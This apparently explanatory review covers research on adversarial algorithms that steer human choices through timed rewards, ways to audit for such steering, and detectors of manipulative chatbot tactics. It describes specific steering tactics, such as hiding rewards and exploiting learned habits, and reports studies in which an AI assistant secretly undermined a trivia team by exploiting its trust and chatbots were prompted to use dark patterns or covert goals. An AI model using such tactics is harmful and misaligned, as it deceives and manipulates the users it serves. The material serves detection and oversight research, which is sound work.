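The learner has won three prizes in seven presses of the left button and none in its one press of the right. In its experience, left is clearly better. Someone who could see behind both buttons would have won all six prizes.

Psychologists describe this general tendency with the matching equation. *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions* explains that the ratio of responses to two options roughly follows the ratio of rewards each has produced, a pattern best established in animals. The equation leaves out rewards that were available but never obtained.

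The schedule misleads the learner through the selection of results, even though every prize is real and the learner sees the true result of every press. The letting company's chatbot misled in a similar way when it quoted an accurate rent and left out the heating.

### Three experiments on people

For the two-button task, Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the learner model to data from 484 people, published by Dan and Loewenstein's group. They then tested the closed-loop adversary on 157 new participants from the paid-task website Amazon Mechanical Turk. These participants pressed the target button 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the simulated learner. The researchers suggest that the drop may reflect differences between the two groups of people.

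The 50% baseline is an assumption, because the experiment had no control group playing under a neutral schedule. If people already preferred the target's side, that preference would explain some of the 20-point difference, but it would have to be remarkably strong to explain all of it.

The researchers found the tactics in the table above when they examined simulated games. The adversary usually began with a run of prizes on the target. Once the learner had settled on the target, the adversary "burned" the other button's prizes by placing them in rounds when the learner was unlikely to press it, and spread out the target's prizes to save some for later. After the learner strayed to the other button, the adversary briefly put more prizes on the target. It also exploited a habit that the simple Q-learner in the example lacks. Some simulated people who tried the other button and won nothing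 returned to the target on the next round, so the adversary put a prize on the other button in that round.

These tactics were specific to people. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against a Q-learning program, and it steered the program to the target in 73.4% of rounds. The same adversary succeeded in only 58.1% of rounds against the model of human players, and the adversary trained for humans succeeded in 55.2% against Q-learning. An operator with a poor model of its users would apparently gain little from this method.

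The second experiment tested whether an adversary could cause mistakes. Participants saw 350 shapes, one after another, and had to press the space bar for a common "go" shape but not for a rare "no-go" shape. The adversary controlled only the order of the shapes, 90% of which had to be "go". It was open-loop, so it could not react to participants' responses. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for the 770 people who saw a random order.

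The effect is small, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two conditions. They had collected the random-order group's data earlier to fit the learner model. They also excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors. Still, the adversary's solution makes sense. It moved "no-go" shapes towards the end, when people make more mistakes, but kept them spread out because a cluster would have made people more cautious.

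In the third experiment, participants played an investor in a ten-round trust game. Each round, the investor received 20 units and could give any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter tripled that amount, and the adversary, playing the trustee, returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled sum. Dezfouli and colleagues first recorded 232 people playing against random repayments, who tended to invest more after a generous repayment. The researchers then trained two adversaries with different objectives.

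The first goal, tested on 209 people, was to earn as much as possible. The system repaid generously at the start, cut its repayments sharply once people were investing, and returned nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little early on, it sometimes repaid as much as 75% to draw out larger investments. It earned significantly more than the random trustee had.

The second adversary was trained by the same method as the exploitative one, but its objective was to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. Tested on 155 people, it left a smaller gap than either of the others. To do this, it also had to influence how much the investor handed over. If the investor hands over 10 units, the trustee holds 30 and can return 10, which leaves both with 20. If she hands over fewer than 5, she ends the round ahead even if the trustee returns nothing. The adversary therefore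 made large repayments early to raise investments to a level at which it could equalize earnings.

### Competitions to design a schedule

Dan and Loewenstein wanted to know whether mathematical models of choice steer people better than psychological intuition does. They called the use of such models "choice engineering", unlike "choice architecture", the established term for nudging by qualitative principles. Entrants in the competition could submit a static schedule of prizes, fixed in advance, or a dynamic one that responded to each participant. About $6 \times 10^{46}$ static schedules satisfy the rule of 25 prizes per button, too many to test them all on people.

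Simulations before the competition tested reward schedules on a Q-learning program. Putting the target's prizes first and the other button's last, as an intuitive designer might, made the program choose the target 55% of the time. A static schedule optimised for Q-learning reached 64%, and a dynamic one reached 70%. Schedules optimised for CATIE, a different model of choice, did worse than the intuitive one, at 53% and 52%.

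Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), a press release on the organisers' results, reports that the most effective schedule with people was based on CATIE and significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning or on intuition alone. CATIE combines several tendencies, including following trends, repeating the last choice and exploring.

That result seems to apply only to the static schedules, because a dynamic entry did better than all of them. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes this entry, a program called RaCaS. It is based on a hunch that people like regularity and will stay with an option to see a pattern continue, and it contains no fitted model of people.

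RaCaS began by rewarding every second press of the target button, then every third, fourth and fifth, before giving rewards more often again towards the end of the game. If the participant tried the other button, the pattern stopped and resumed only when she returned to the target and stayed there. The program put the other button's prizes in rounds where she would probably be collecting a prize on the target, and saved the rest for the final rounds.

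The two versions of RaCaS led their 262 participants to choose the target in 69.8% of rounds. The better version beat the leading static schedule by between 3 and 8 percentage points. Participants won about 25 prizes on average, no more than they would have by pressing at random. Those who divided their presses fairly evenly won 28, compared with 24.6 for the rest.

This is an independent test of the same kind of steering rather than a replication of Dezfouli and colleagues' system, and the two results are very close. Because different people took part, we can't use the figures to rank the methods, but a few hand-written rules evidently steered choices about as effectively as a trained adversary did. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain whether the attraction to patterns is the reason. RaCaS also hid prizes much as the adversary did, and they did not test a version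 that hid prizes without the pattern.

Better models of the learner may strengthen the engineering approach. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) combine neural networks with psychological models and question the common assumption that a few running estimates can summarise a person's past rewards.

A model can predict people's choices well and still be useless for an adversary to practise on. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), which evaluates a model called Centaur as a substitute for human participants, illustrates this with a much simpler model that repeats earlier choices. The simpler model predicts people reasonably well in a task where the better of two options changes halfway through, because people often repeat their choices. An adversary that practised on a model like this would learn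 little about how rewards affect choices, since rewards would barely affect the model.

### From two buttons to feeds, games and shops

Feeds, games and shops share some features of the task. They offer people the same kinds of choice again and again, and their operators control much of what people find and when. Users see the result of the option they picked but rarely what the others would have given them. Operators also have far more records of past choices than any laboratory. Dan and Loewenstein's everyday example is a seminar organiser who knows which guest lecturers are the most interesting and has to spread them over the year to keep attendance up.

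Steering also seems easier in the laboratory for other reasons. Participants have no existing preference for one button over another, and a mistake costs them a cent. A shopper choosing between two phones can read reviews, ask a friend or go elsewhere. The experiments lasted a few hundred choices at most and measured only what people did during the task, so they give no evidence that anyone's preferences changed after the task ended.

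Results on nudges suggest how much smaller an effect can be outside such tasks. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that put the average effect of nudges at 0.04 standard deviations after correcting for the tendency of journals to publish positive results, compared with 1.16 for RaCaS. They argue that their figure is a lower bound because they chose several details of the program arbitrarily and could have improved them. That may be true of the two-button task, but the result is little evidence of how large the effect would be in a shop. CSIRO (2021), the Australian research agency where Dezfouli worked, quoted him as calling the research "theoretical" though its implications were "potentially quite staggering", and the evidence so far better supports the first description.

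A company may be able to do more than these researchers did. It has no duty to reward both options equally, so it can reward people more for the choice it prefers. It also may not need a learner model. Dezfouli and colleagues needed one because people respond slowly and training takes so many attempts, but a service with millions of users gets that many responses through normal use. Recommenders that train on clicks already learn from users directly, and so do language models that train on their users' approval.

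As a general defence, Zhu suggests limiting how much control the adversary has over the learner. One way would be to stop a service from adjusting rewards to each user's history. This would probably help only somewhat, since static schedules in the competition also steered people. Requiring equal rewards would not be enough either, because every schedule in the competition met that requirement. An auditor would need the timing of all the prizes, including those that nobody found, but a user's history contains only the prizes she found.

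## Detecting steering in a record of choices

In the two-button experiment, the adversary got people to press the target button 70% of the time. A log with 70 left presses out of 100 isn't enough to show steering, because someone who prefers the left button could produce the same log. An investigator needs a pattern that ordinary preference is unlikely to produce, perhaps in how the person responds to wins and losses or in where the system put the rewards.

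### Where a preference settles

In *Attractor Inversion*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, George, Iyer and colleagues study how people respond to losses. They fit a very small neural network to people's choices and work out the point where its predicted preference settles after a long run of identical results. They treat a shift in that point as a sign of steering.

The point is in log-odds. If a person presses left with probability $p$, the log-odds are

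$$L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Even odds give 0, a 75% chance gives about 1.1, and a 25% chance gives about −1.1. To convert back, $p = 1/(1+e^{-L})$.

A fixed point is a preference that one more event of the same kind would leave unchanged. We can work one out by hand for the simple Q-learner from the four-round game, whose log-odds of pressing left are $4(Q_L - Q_R)$. When $Q_L$ is 0.5 and $Q_R$ is 0, the log-odds are 2 and the chance of pressing left is 88%. If the learner then presses left three times and wins nothing, each loss halves $Q_L$. The log-odds fall to 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the chance of pressing left falls to 73%, 62% and 56%. With more losses the log-odds approach 0, where another loss makes no difference, so the fixed point for "left, no prize" is 0, or indifference. For "left, prize" it is 4, a 98% chance of pressing left. Both are attractors, meaning that nearby preferences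 move towards them.

Nobody has such a formula for a real person, so researchers must estimate one from choices. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, found that networks with one to four units often predicted the choices of animals and people better than standard psychological models did, and about as well as larger networks. Networks this small are also easier to interpret. The researchers plotted the change in log-odds after each kind of event against the log-odds before it, and the fixed points are where the change is zero. In one monkey, unrewarded choices moved the preference back towards indifference, as they do in the Q-learner.

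George and colleagues turn this into an audit:

1. Fit a small network to each user's log of choices and rewards. Theirs had four units. The networks in the 2020 experiments had ten for the two-button task and eight for the go/no-go task, according to Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, in *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*.
2. Find the network's fixed point for one particular event, choosing a given option and getting nothing.
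3. Compare it with the range of fixed points among users whom nobody has steered.
4. Flag users whose fixed point has drifted outside that range.

### A move from 44% to 75%

In the two-button task, the fixed point for pressing one of the buttons and winning nothing was −0.24 (a probability of about 0.44) under ordinary conditions and +1.11 (about 0.75) under the adversary. The meaning of this change depends on which button positive numbers favour. If they favour the losing button, people who weren't steered would slightly prefer the other button after a long losing streak, while steered people would still press the losing one three times out of four. That would make sense if the losing button was the target, because the adversary spread out the target's prizes, and people may have learned that a losing streak would end.

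The fixed points for rewarded presses did not shift significantly. ICML's website has two abstracts for the paper. In one, George and colleagues say that adversaries reshape "the entire attractor landscape", and in the other they say that only specific components change. The second fits the two-button results better.

In the go/no-go task, the fixed point for "no-go" shapes moved from −2.81 to +1.32, or from 6% to 79%. The fixed point for "go" shapes split into several unstable ones, points that a preference moves away from after the slightest disturbance.

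There are two abstracts, which suggests that these are workshop versions, though the website does not confirm it. Neither abstract names the source of the data or reports a test on a real platform. George and colleagues probably reused the data that Dezfouli and colleagues put online, since the tasks match.

If they did, the go/no-go result looks odd, because steered participants made only about two more errors than the others over 350 shapes, which is hard to reconcile with a jump from 6% to 79%. The likely explanation is that the fixed point describes a long unbroken run of "no-go" shapes, which no participant saw because there were only 35 of them and the adversary kept them apart. The network had to extrapolate to such a run, and small differences in the data can greatly change an extrapolation.

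The fixed point may also shift even if the adversary hasn't changed how people learn. A steered person sees a different sequence of wins and losses from an unsteered one, and this alone may change the fitted network, even if the person follows the same rules throughout. Researchers could check this by running a simulated learner with unchanging rules under both schedules, fitting a small network to each set of choices and comparing the fixed points. If the fixed point still moved, it could still help detect steering, but the shift would be evidence about the schedule rather than about damage to anyone's decision-making.

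### From a group difference to a single user

George and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for the shift in the two-button task, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But a small p-value is little evidence of how well the audit would classify one user. Suppose that individual fixed points have a standard deviation of 1.5, a figure invented for illustration, and that the groups contain 484 and 157 people, as in the 2020 experiment. The shift of 1.35 would be almost ten times its standard error, which is overwhelming evidence that the groups differ. Yet they would overlap so much that a detector that flagged the highest 5% of unsteered users would catch only about 23% of the steered ones. The real standard deviation therefore matters more to an auditor than the p-value does.

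An auditor who looks only at fixed points may be unable to detect that some users were steered. George and colleagues classify 36% of people as resistant, and these people were close to indifferent at baseline. If steering hardly moved their fixed points, the auditor could not tell that the service had tried to steer them.

The amount of data needed is another difficulty. Ji-An and colleagues needed between 500 and 3,000 choices per subject before tiny networks beat simpler models. They reduced this to 350 in one task by training a large network on many subjects, then using it to teach a small network for each individual. The two-button game has only 100 choices. Borrowing information from other people helps with short records, but it might also hide what is unusual about a person, which an auditor needs to see.

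Ji-An and colleagues also warn that log-odds don't describe the whole state of a network with more than one unit. Two people could have the same log-odds today and respond differently to the next loss. A single fixed point therefore only summarizes a four-unit network, and an auditor who relies on it may miss other changes in the network's state.

Video apps record thousands of choices per user, but the options change each time. An auditor would first have to reduce these records to a few repeated choices, such as whether to watch the next video or leave. The auditor would also need data from unsteered users to set the reference range, and a service that has always ranked videos by watch time may have no such users.

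George and colleagues claim that the audit could identify vulnerable people before any manipulation begins. They found a correlation of −0.60 between a person's baseline fixed point and susceptibility, so the baseline accounts for about a third of the variation in susceptibility. The slope was −0.86. The units suggest that they measured susceptibility as the shift in the fixed point. If so, a person who started one unit lower moved 0.86 units further up and ended only 0.14 units lower, which means that people finished in much the same place wherever they started.

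Measurement error alone can produce a negative correlation between people's baselines and their apparent shifts. If someone's baseline comes out too low by chance, the next measurement will probably be higher, and the person will seem to have shifted. Even if the two measurements were unrelated, as long as they varied equally, the change between them would have a correlation of about −0.71 with the baseline, and the reported −0.60 is no stronger than that. Researchers could settle this by measuring unsteered people twice and checking whether the same correlation appears. An operator could also use a working measure of susceptibility to choose whom to target, which is another reason for caution.

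An operator who knew the reference range could train its system to stay inside it just by adding a penalty to the adversary's objective for moving a user's fixed point too far. The penalty would probably reduce how much the system could steer people, so the audit might still be useful as a limit, but the number of alarms would no longer indicate how much steering occurred.

### Testing the schedule itself

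An auditor can avoid many of these problems by examining the rewards. In the two-button task, the adversary tended to place prizes for the button it was steering the person away from in rounds when the person was unlikely to press it. A schedule set independently of the person's behavior would show this pattern only by chance.

To test for steering, an auditor fits a model that predicts each choice from the person's earlier ones. It doesn't have to be the company's model. For each of the 100 rounds, the auditor uses the model to estimate how likely the person was to press the other button, then marks the 50 rounds where that was least likely. If the 25 prizes on that button were placed without regard to the person, about half of them should be in the marked rounds.

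Suppose 20 of them are. If each placement is independent and has an even chance of landing in a marked round, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{25 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = 2.5$. Twenty is therefore three standard deviations above what we would expect. A result at least that high would occur by chance about once in 490 games. (A round can hold only one prize per button, which reduces the standard deviation to about 2.2 and makes the result slightly more surprising.)

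A result that an innocent schedule would produce one time in 490 is persuasive for a single person whom the auditor had a reason to investigate. But an auditor who tested a million users would get about 2,000 such results even if the schedule were innocent.

Pooling users makes the test much stronger. If 1,000 people each played a game with its own schedule, and an average of 13 prizes per person fell in the marked rounds, no individual result would look suspicious. But the total would be 13,000 instead of 12,500, which is more than six standard deviations too high. Pooling works only if the schedules are independent. If everyone got the same fixed schedule, 1,000 users would provide little more evidence than one.

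The simple count can also mislead because prizes affect choices. A random schedule may happen to place prizes in clusters. After two prizes on the left, the person presses left more often, and then the next left prize in the cluster arrives. That prize seems to follow her preference, but the earlier prizes caused the preference.

A better test checks whether her choices help to predict the next placement once the auditor has accounted for the round number and all earlier placements. In the notation of the control problem, a schedule that ignores her satisfies

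$$P(u_t \mid t,\, u_{1:t-1},\, a_{1:t-1}) = P(u_t \mid t,\, u_{1:t-1})$$

where $u_t$ is the placement in round $t$ and $a_{1:t-1}$ are her earlier choices. The auditor fits one model of placements with her choices and one without them, and compares their predictions on new data. If the choices help, the system was reacting to her. This should also catch RaCaS, the program that rewarded people in patterns, because it reacted to choices even though it had no fitted model of people.

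A schedule can pass this test and still steer people. Neither the static schedules in the competition nor the order of shapes in the go/no-go task depended on anyone's choices, so the auditor would have to look at timing. In the go/no-go task, the adversary moved "no-go" shapes towards the end. If the company claimed that the order was random, this shift would be hard to see in one person's sequence but should be clear in the combined sequences of 139 people.

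A schedule can also react to people's choices, and so fail the test, for good reasons. A language app may give easier exercises to a student who is struggling, and a shop may send a discount to a customer who hasn't bought anything for months. The two-button adversary was suspicious because it put prizes where people were unlikely to find them, while a company that wanted its customers to enjoy a discount would do the opposite. But a company might also hide discounts just to save money.

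Auditors could adapt the test to advice. In *Learning to Lie*, researchers gave a team of three people an AI assistant for a trivia game that was secretly working against them. The assistant learned a model of how their trust changed and used it to harm the team's decisions. If such an assistant saves its wrong answers for when the team trusts it most, its mistakes will cluster at those moments, whereas an honest assistant's mistakes should depend mainly on how hard the questions are.

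### What a user's own history leaves out

Users cannot run the schedule test on themselves because they see only the prizes they find. The learner in the eight-round game, for example, pressed right only once, in round 5, and won nothing.

That history is equally consistent with a game that had no prizes on the right and one that had a prize there in every round except the fifth. Even if the learner knew that the right button had exactly three prizes, the prizes could have been in any three of the seven rounds in which the learner pressed left. That leaves 35 possible arrangements, many of which would not look like steering.

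Combining users' histories helps when everyone gets the same schedule of prizes, because someone will have pressed the right-hand button in round 3 and found the prize. It works badly against a system that reacts to each person, since the prize one user found may never have existed for another. The auditor needs the company's logs, which outsiders get only if the company shares them or a law compels it to.

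An auditor needs a log of the rewards available on every option in every round, not just the completed purchases. The log also has to show when the system placed each reward and what information it had about the user at the time. If the system places rewards partly at random, the log should include the probabilities, because otherwise the auditor can't tell a deliberate placement from a random one. Many companies may not keep all this, as they have little reason to store offers that nobody saw.

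### Inconsistent choices, response times and sudden changes

Without those logs, an investigator might look for inconsistent choices, such as a shopper preferring phone A to phone B, B to C, and C to A. Steering could cause this, but it also happens when the options are about equally good, when two people share an account, or when someone is tired or wants to try something new.

Steering can also make people more consistent. If a person chooses between two buttons at random, pressing each half the time, any two of her presses match 50% of the time. If steering makes her press the target button 70% of the time, they match 58% of the time. A detector that looked for inconsistency would rate her as more normal when she was steered.

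Response times are also ambiguous. A customer might decide quickly because of false urgency or because she knows what she wants, and slowly because she is resisting pressure or because her phone rang. People also speed up with practice, so the investigator would have to compare each person's times with her own earlier times on similar choices, and even then could not tell whether a faster or a slower decision was suspicious.

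Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Manipulate*, recorded response times while 120 people dealt with manipulative and neutral chatbot replies. Their main measure of vulnerability combines compliance, trust and emotional reaction but leaves out response time. They also give two values, 0.71 and 0.90, for what appears to be the same correlation between the strength of the manipulation and this measure. Their study is weak evidence about vulnerability in general and doesn't establish response time as a sign of manipulation.

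A sudden change of preference may be a sign of steering, but it can also have other causes. If a cautious saver starts buying high-risk funds a week after she begins using an investment chatbot, the chatbot may have influenced her, but she may also have inherited money or followed her brother's recommendation. The way people learn also seems to vary during ordinary tasks. *Harnessing the flexibility of neural networks to predict dynamic theoretical parameters underlying human choice behavior* describes a network that estimates changes in people's learning from trial to trial in a standard two-option task, where nobody was trying to steer them.

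People's circumstances also affect how they respond to the same treatment. *Lifetime stressor exposure is associated with altered trust formation and social learning in dynamic interactions* reports a link between lifetime stress and how people build trust in a repeated investment game. An auditor who flagged unusual investors in such a game might pick out people who have had stressful lives.

A search for sudden changes would miss gradual steering. For example, a recommender that draws someone into longer and longer video series may never cause an abrupt shift.

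Timing becomes more informative when many people change together. Suppose a company introduces a new recommender in one region in March and in another in June. If preferences shift in March only in the first region, and in June in the second, then private events in users' lives probably don't explain the shifts. The investigator still has to rule out holidays and price changes, and to show that the new recommender steered people rather than just helping them find things they liked.

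### When the service steers few of its users

Rare steering causes the same trouble with false alarms as rare manipulative conversations do, and a formula shows how much depends on the rarity. Let $b$ be the share of users whom the service steers. Let $s$ be the detector's sensitivity, the share of steered users it flags, and let $f$ be its false-alarm rate, the share of unsteered users it flags by mistake. The share of alerts that are correct is

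$$\frac{sb}{sb + f(1-b)}$$

For a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate, this gives:

| Share of users steered | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 50% | 95% |

The assumed sensitivity of 90% is probably too high. If it were 23%, as in the earlier illustration, and the service steered 1% of its users, only about 4% of alerts would be correct.

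A detector with 90% sensitivity would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.9% for even half its alerts to be correct. Another option is to require two detectors to agree. If each has 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate, and their errors are independent, about 77% of the joint alerts would be correct, but the pair would catch only 81% of steered users. The errors probably wouldn't be independent, though. Someone who has just lost her job may respond differently to losses and also change what she buys, and both detectors would flag her.

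Asking whether a service steers its users is often more useful than asking which users it has steered. The detector would flag about 500 of 10,000 unsteered users, with a standard deviation of about 22. If the service steered 100 of the 10,000, the expected number flagged would rise to 585. An excess of 85 would be strong evidence of steering, even though the auditor could not tell which of the 585 had been steered.

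This calculation requires an accurate false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 5.85% instead of 5%, the same 585 alerts would appear even if nobody had been steered. A laboratory estimate is unlikely to be that accurate for a real shop or video service, where people differ more and have more reasons to change their minds. The company could measure the rate by running the detector on a randomly chosen group of users for whom it places rewards at random.

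## Detecting manipulative tactics in conversation

Testing a reward schedule requires logs that companies rarely share, but anyone who talks to a chatbot can save the conversation. Several research groups have built programs that search this kind of text for tactics such as false urgency or appeals to guilt.

### Building a text detector

Most of these detectors come about in four steps:

1. The researchers write a list of tactics and define each one. Recent lists have between five and 17 entries.
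2. People read sample dialogues and label the tactics they find.
3. The researchers build a program that produces such labels itself. They can train a classifier, often a small language model whose internal weights they adjust until its answers match the labels. Or they can prompt a large language model to act as a judge, giving it the definitions and perhaps a few labelled examples. A prompted judge needs no training, so the labels serve mainly to check it.
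4. They decide whether to score single replies or whole conversations, and how high a score has to be to raise an alarm.

False alarms become more likely as a conversation gets longer. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5% of honest replies, and a conversation counts as manipulative if it contains any flagged reply. If the errors are independent, the probability that an honest conversation with ten replies is flagged is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

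### How well people agree on the labels

A detector can't be much more trustworthy than the labels it relies on, so researchers check whether two annotators label the same text alike. Counting how often they agree can mislead when manipulative tactics are rare. If each annotator flags 5 replies out of 100 as manipulative, and never the same ones, they agree on 90 replies but on none of the flagged ones.

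Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of replies on which the annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each flagged as many replies as before but picked them at random. In the example, $p_e$ is $0.05^2 + 0.95^2 = 0.905$, so kappa is about −0.05, slightly worse than chance.

A real case comes from Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, who built a program that monitors a chatbot and warns its user about dark patterns. Two of the researchers independently labelled 150 chatbot replies. Their published figures imply these counts:

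| | Coder 2 flagged it | Coder 2 did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder 1 flagged it** | 40 | 7 |
| **Coder 1 did not** | 7 | 96 |

They agreed on 136 of the 150 replies, so $p_o$ is 0.907. Each flagged 47 replies, or 31.3%, which gives $p_e = 0.313^2 + 0.687^2 = 0.570$. Kappa is therefore $0.337/0.430$, or 0.78, which is high for this kind of judgement. But the researchers had instructed the chatbot to produce particular dark patterns at set points, and some were fairly blatant, such as a claim to remember the smell of bread.

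Smith and colleagues examined subtler material in the pilot for DISARM, an interface that shows users the tactics and hidden objective of an experimental chatbot. They had toned the chatbot down after volunteers in a preliminary study saw through it too easily. The pilot's kappas were 0.352 to 0.486 between two researchers and 0.010 to 0.106 between the researchers and a language-model classifier. If the researchers and the classifier had each flagged half the replies, the researchers would have agreed with each other on 68% to 74% of them, and the classifier's labels would have matched the researchers' on 51% to 55%, compared with 50% by chance.

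The test covered only one classifier and 100 replies, and the humans disagreed so much that it is hard to say how wrong the classifier was. The chatbot's plan recorded the tactic it chose for each reply, so comparing the classifier's and the humans' judgments with that plan would show which were closer. None of the 12 volunteers rejected outright a label drawn from the plan, but this is weak support for the labels, since people who have just read that a sentence is an appeal to guilt can often see it that way.

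### Datasets of manipulative dialogue

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) built the best-known dataset, *MentalManip*, from dialogues in film scripts. Manipulation is rare even in films, so they filtered a corpus of 220,579 exchanges. They tried using GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, to find the manipulative dialogues, but only 464 of the 1,378 finds they checked were manipulative. The model tended to mistake swearing and general nastiness for manipulation. They instead combined a list of 175 typical phrases with a classifier trained on their own corrections, and three students labelled each dialogue selected this way.

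Other researchers have looked for more natural speech. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection via Data Augmentation and Distillation*, built a dataset called ReaMent from transcripts of unscripted web videos. In *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), Khanna and colleagues objected that films follow tropes, and drew their MultiManip dataset from reality shows, where several people may be manipulating each other at once. (Whether reality shows are free of tropes is another matter.)

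In all three datasets, people manipulate other people. Two others from 2025, ChatbotManip and PersuSafety, concern language models, and Shen and colleagues describe both in their survey of earlier work. PersuSafety mainly tests the model as a persuader, measuring whether it refuses an unethical persuasion task and which strategies it uses if it doesn't.

| Dataset | Origin and size | Labels |
|---|---|---|
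| MentalManip | 4,000 film dialogues between two people | Manipulative or not; 11 techniques; 5 vulnerabilities of the victim |
| ReaMent | 5,000 dialogues from web videos | Manipulative or not |
| MultiManip | 220 reality-show dialogues among several people | Manipulative or not; one or more techniques |
| ChatbotManip | 553 dialogues written by language models | Manipulation by a chatbot |
| PersuSafety | Tasks and simulated dialogues written by language models, with human checks | Refusals; unethical strategies |

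Agreement among the annotators was again moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two people) of 0.596 for MentalManip and 0.52 for ReaMent. Both datasets define manipulation as using language to influence someone's state of mind for the manipulator's own benefit. According to Wang and colleagues, this matches one of the explanations of manipulative influence in Anne Barnhill's work, but its boundaries are odd. It excludes a father who guilt-trips his daughter for her own good and, read literally, includes a salesman who honestly describes a good car. MentalManip also lists "persuasion or seduction" as one of its 11 manipulation techniques.

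### Scores on MentalManip

The usual test uses only the 2,915 dialogues on which all three annotators agreed, so it leaves out the most debatable cases. About 69% of them are manipulative, and a program that always answered "manipulative" would therefore be right 69% of the time. The scores look less impressive beside that figure:

| Detector | Accuracy | Non-manipulative dialogues flagged |
|---|---|---|
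| Always "manipulative" | 69% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted (2024) | 66% | 35% |
| Llama-2-13B, trained on MentalManip (2024) | 77% | about 39% |
| GPT-5 Chat, prompted (2025) | 73% | about 80% |
| MiniCPM3-4B, trained by Gao and colleagues (2025) | 79% | 47% |

The approximate figures are calculated from the published precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of manipulative dialogues found). GPT-5 Chat appears to have flagged about four in five of the non-manipulative dialogues, more than twice GPT-4 Turbo's rate, though the two teams used different prompts and samples. GPT-5 Chat's agreement with the labels, measured by kappa, was only about 0.20.

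Gao and colleagues had a large model write new dialogues by recombining old ones with the same label, then explain the correct answers and criticise wrong explanations. They trained a much smaller model on this material, then on plain yes-or-no answers. The smaller model beat GPT-5 Chat by six points, but it beat the classifier that Wang and colleagues trained in 2024 by less than two. With a test set of 583 dialogues, the second difference could easily be chance. Newer models may do better, but high accuracy on film dialogue would still be limited evidence that a model can detect manipulation by chatbots, because chatbots seldom shout at people or call them worthless.

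A detector's errors also change with the setting. On a small set of courtroom dialogues, nearly all the dialogues GPT-5 Chat flagged were manipulative, but it missed more than half of the manipulative ones. Anyone who set a detection threshold using films would have to reset it for courtrooms, and presumably for financial advice.

False alarms would be the main problem in practice. The classifier from Gao and colleagues caught 362 of 403 manipulative dialogues but also flagged 84 of 180 non-manipulative ones. If it made errors at the same rates on a service where 1% of conversations were manipulative, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. Gao and colleagues sensibly recommend using such systems to support decisions under human oversight, but the reviewers would mostly be reading innocent conversations.

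### Google DeepMind's judge for eight tactics

Akbulut and colleagues used a language model as a judge to measure propensity. With advice from outside experts, they chose eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, making people doubt those around them, making people doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. They gave the judge definitions and a few examples.

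To check it, the team assembled 499 chatbot replies from 271 conversations, some simulated and some from early versions of their experiments. Crowd workers and others supplied 5,401 labels. The results depended heavily on which replies went into the test:

- On clear examples, which two to five professors had labelled for each tactic, the judge's accuracy was 94.8%.
- On a harder set, its accuracy was 57.3%, and people disagreed with about three in ten of its alarms. This set consisted of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, so it had many borderline cases and no obvious negatives.

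The experts also labelled a few of the hard cases. Their agreement with the judge was 0.15 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, and their agreement with the lay annotators was −0.046. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the judge's labels reflect a more stable, if conservative, concept of the tactics than lay people's labels do. The evidence for this seems weak, since 0.15 is not far from chance and the sample was small. The figures are better evidence that experts and lay people read the same definitions differently.

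A judge this uncertain about single replies may still be useful for comparing groups of replies. The team used it on the experiments about public policy, the only topic for which they had validated it. It flagged 30.3% of replies when the model was told to use manipulative tactics, and 8.8% when the model had only a covert goal. In simulated conversations the figures were 64.5% and 22.3%, compared with 1.9% when the model only had to help someone decide.

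The judge flagged so few of the helpful replies that its false-alarm rate on ordinary help must be low, but the rate could be higher on one-sided arguments. A reply that honestly warns of a policy's dangers is the kind of borderline case the judge did badly on, and a model with a covert goal would produce more such replies. Some of the 8.8% could therefore be false alarms. False alarms are less likely to explain the large gap between the two prompts, because the model argued for one side under both.

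### How AI Watchdog chose its classifier

AI Watchdog's classifier had to check each reply during a live conversation and identify one of five dark patterns from a benchmark called DarkBench, so that the program could warn the user immediately. Poonsiriwong and colleagues considered only open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because a small one could eventually run on the user's device and keep private conversations there.

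The researchers tested nine models on 90 replies each, 30 of which were supposed to contain a dark pattern. Five models caught all 30 but also flagged between 11 and 54 of the other 60. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had the best balance. It missed two dark patterns and wrongly flagged five replies, for an accuracy of 92%, and the researchers chose it.

In the experiment, the classifier's agreement with the script fell to about 80%. Each participant saw 28 replies, ten of them with a planned dark pattern. On average, the classifier caught 8.7 of the ten and also flagged 4.4 of the other 18, so about a third of the replies it flagged had no planned dark pattern. The human coders found dark patterns in only 2% of replies without a planned one, which suggests that most of these extra flags were false alarms. Some decline was to be expected, because the classifier had scored best of nine models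 on a small sample, and the top score in such a comparison is usually partly due to luck.

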